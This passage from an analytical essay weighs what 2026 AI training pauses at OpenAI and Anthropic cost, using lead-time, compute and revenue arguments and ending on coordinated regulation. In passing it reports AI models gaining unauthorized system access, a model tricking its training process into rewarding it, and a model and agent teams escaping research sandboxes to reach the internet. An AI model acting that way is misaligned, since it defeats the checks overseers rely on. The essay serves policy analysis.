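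OpenAI held back its largest planned run beyond the two weeks and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practices) for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

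The same post describes less visible delays from earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to trick the training process into rewarding it. In April, it froze its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. None of this would appear in a count of training pauses, though the engineers' lost months may well have been a bigger loss than the three days of training.

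OpenAI had to stop training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found several ways out. OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had tightened security and, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, barred internet access.

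Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company later said it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved model. That may overstate the delay, because GPT-6.2 probably included improvements that GPT-6.1 would have lacked.

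On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait until January to start pre-training its next flagship model instead of starting in November as planned, a delay of at least six weeks. It was the longest pause of the year and the only one not prompted by an incident. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work during the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time but far from all of it.

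### Seven weeks in the lead

According to Epoch AI, the leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, and the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. These figures give a rough idea of how much time a developer can lose before a competitor overtakes it.

| Delay | Length | Compared with a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September pause | 11 days | About a fifth |
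| OpenAI, summer pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | About two sevenths |
| Anthropic, postponed pre-training | At least 6 weeks | At least six sevenths |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 7 to 15 times as long |

A developer that has just taken the lead could stop for two weeks and probably still be in front, but one that is about to lose the lead could not. The median lead is seven weeks, so half of all leads are shorter. The comparison also assumes that each pause delayed the next model by its full length. The delay could be shorter, because OpenAI and Anthropic both continued some research, or longer, if other teams had to wait for the results of the paused work.

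A company that sells subscriptions can lose the lead for a few weeks without disaster, because the lead changes several times a year even when nobody pauses, and most customers don't switch each time. In Kokotajlo's fast takeoff, losing the lead for that long would be disastrous. Nobody knows when a takeoff would begin, so a developer that expects one can't conclude from a year of harmless pauses that the next pause will also be harmless.

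A pause is a one-time cost only if it doesn't happen again. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If the company had to stop for 25 days every three months, it would lose over a quarter of its training time, which would be a very large growth cost.

A pause can also lead to a recurring alignment tax. During the summer, OpenAI built a monitoring system that checks what its models are doing in training and can alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. On a fixed compute budget, the company can then do only about 83% as much of that work. Over 12 weeks, monitoring uses as much compute as two weeks of that work would use without monitoring. By the end of the year, monitoring will have reduced training by more than the two-week pause did, if OpenAI would otherwise have used all that compute for training. The company hopes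 to develop models that are aligned well enough never to set off the alarms, but it would have to keep monitoring them to know whether it had succeeded.

### Why rising revenue doesn't show that a pause was free

Any loss of sales from a pause in training would come later, when the next model was late or less capable than it would have been. A company earns this month's revenue from models it finished training months ago, and it can keep improving its products during a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued to work on products for customers when it paused training in the summer. The fact that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to attract customers and investors in 2026 therefore doesn't show that their pauses cost them nothing.

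Growth can also hide a large loss. Suppose a company's revenue doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year. If a pause stops this growth for one month, revenue at the end of the year is 3.56 times what it was at the start. Investors would be pleased with 256% growth, even though the company is earning 11% less than it would have without the pause. To measure the loss, they would need to know how fast the company would have grown otherwise. Comparing the company with a competitor doesn't help much if the competitor paused too.

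Anthropic's stock market listing is no better evidence. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News describes as the largest such sale in history. But Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days later, so investors who bought in the sale may not have known about it.

OpenAI wrote of its pause that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company gave no figure and has some reason to exaggerate its sacrifices for safety, but it can see unfinished research that outsiders can't. Better evidence would be how far its model releases slipped behind its internal plans, or whether competitors held the lead for longer than usual after each pause.

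Even a pause that hurts a company may set it back less than continuing would. A worse security breach could have forced OpenAI to stop for months and driven customers away. The 11 days should therefore be compared with whatever delay a serious accident would have caused.

### Waiting together

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for "an extra year or two". No single developer could easily delay that long. At the usual rate, the lead would change hands about seven times in one year. Open models improving at their current pace would catch up with the developer after four months and pull ahead over the next eight.

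Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where the company chooses safety over speed, and pacing across the field, which has to be verifiable and needs governments and companies to coordinate. Amodei argued in his second essay on the subject, in November, that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed that developers assess the risks before each new training run, and that a regulator be able to ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

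If such a law delayed every developer equally, none would fall behind its competitors, and Bostrom's comparison between delay and risk would apply again. Most people now alive would have good reason to support a delay of a year or two if it lowered the risk of extinction by a few percentage points. The delay would still harm those who died during it, and the developers with the most debt might go out of business.

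An American law wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, including the Chinese companies that make many of the best open models. Some of those companies learn from American models, by studying their answers or using them to produce training data, and would probably slow down if the American companies did, though it's hard to predict by how much. If they didn't slow down at all, the American developers could hold back for about four months before someone else took the lead.
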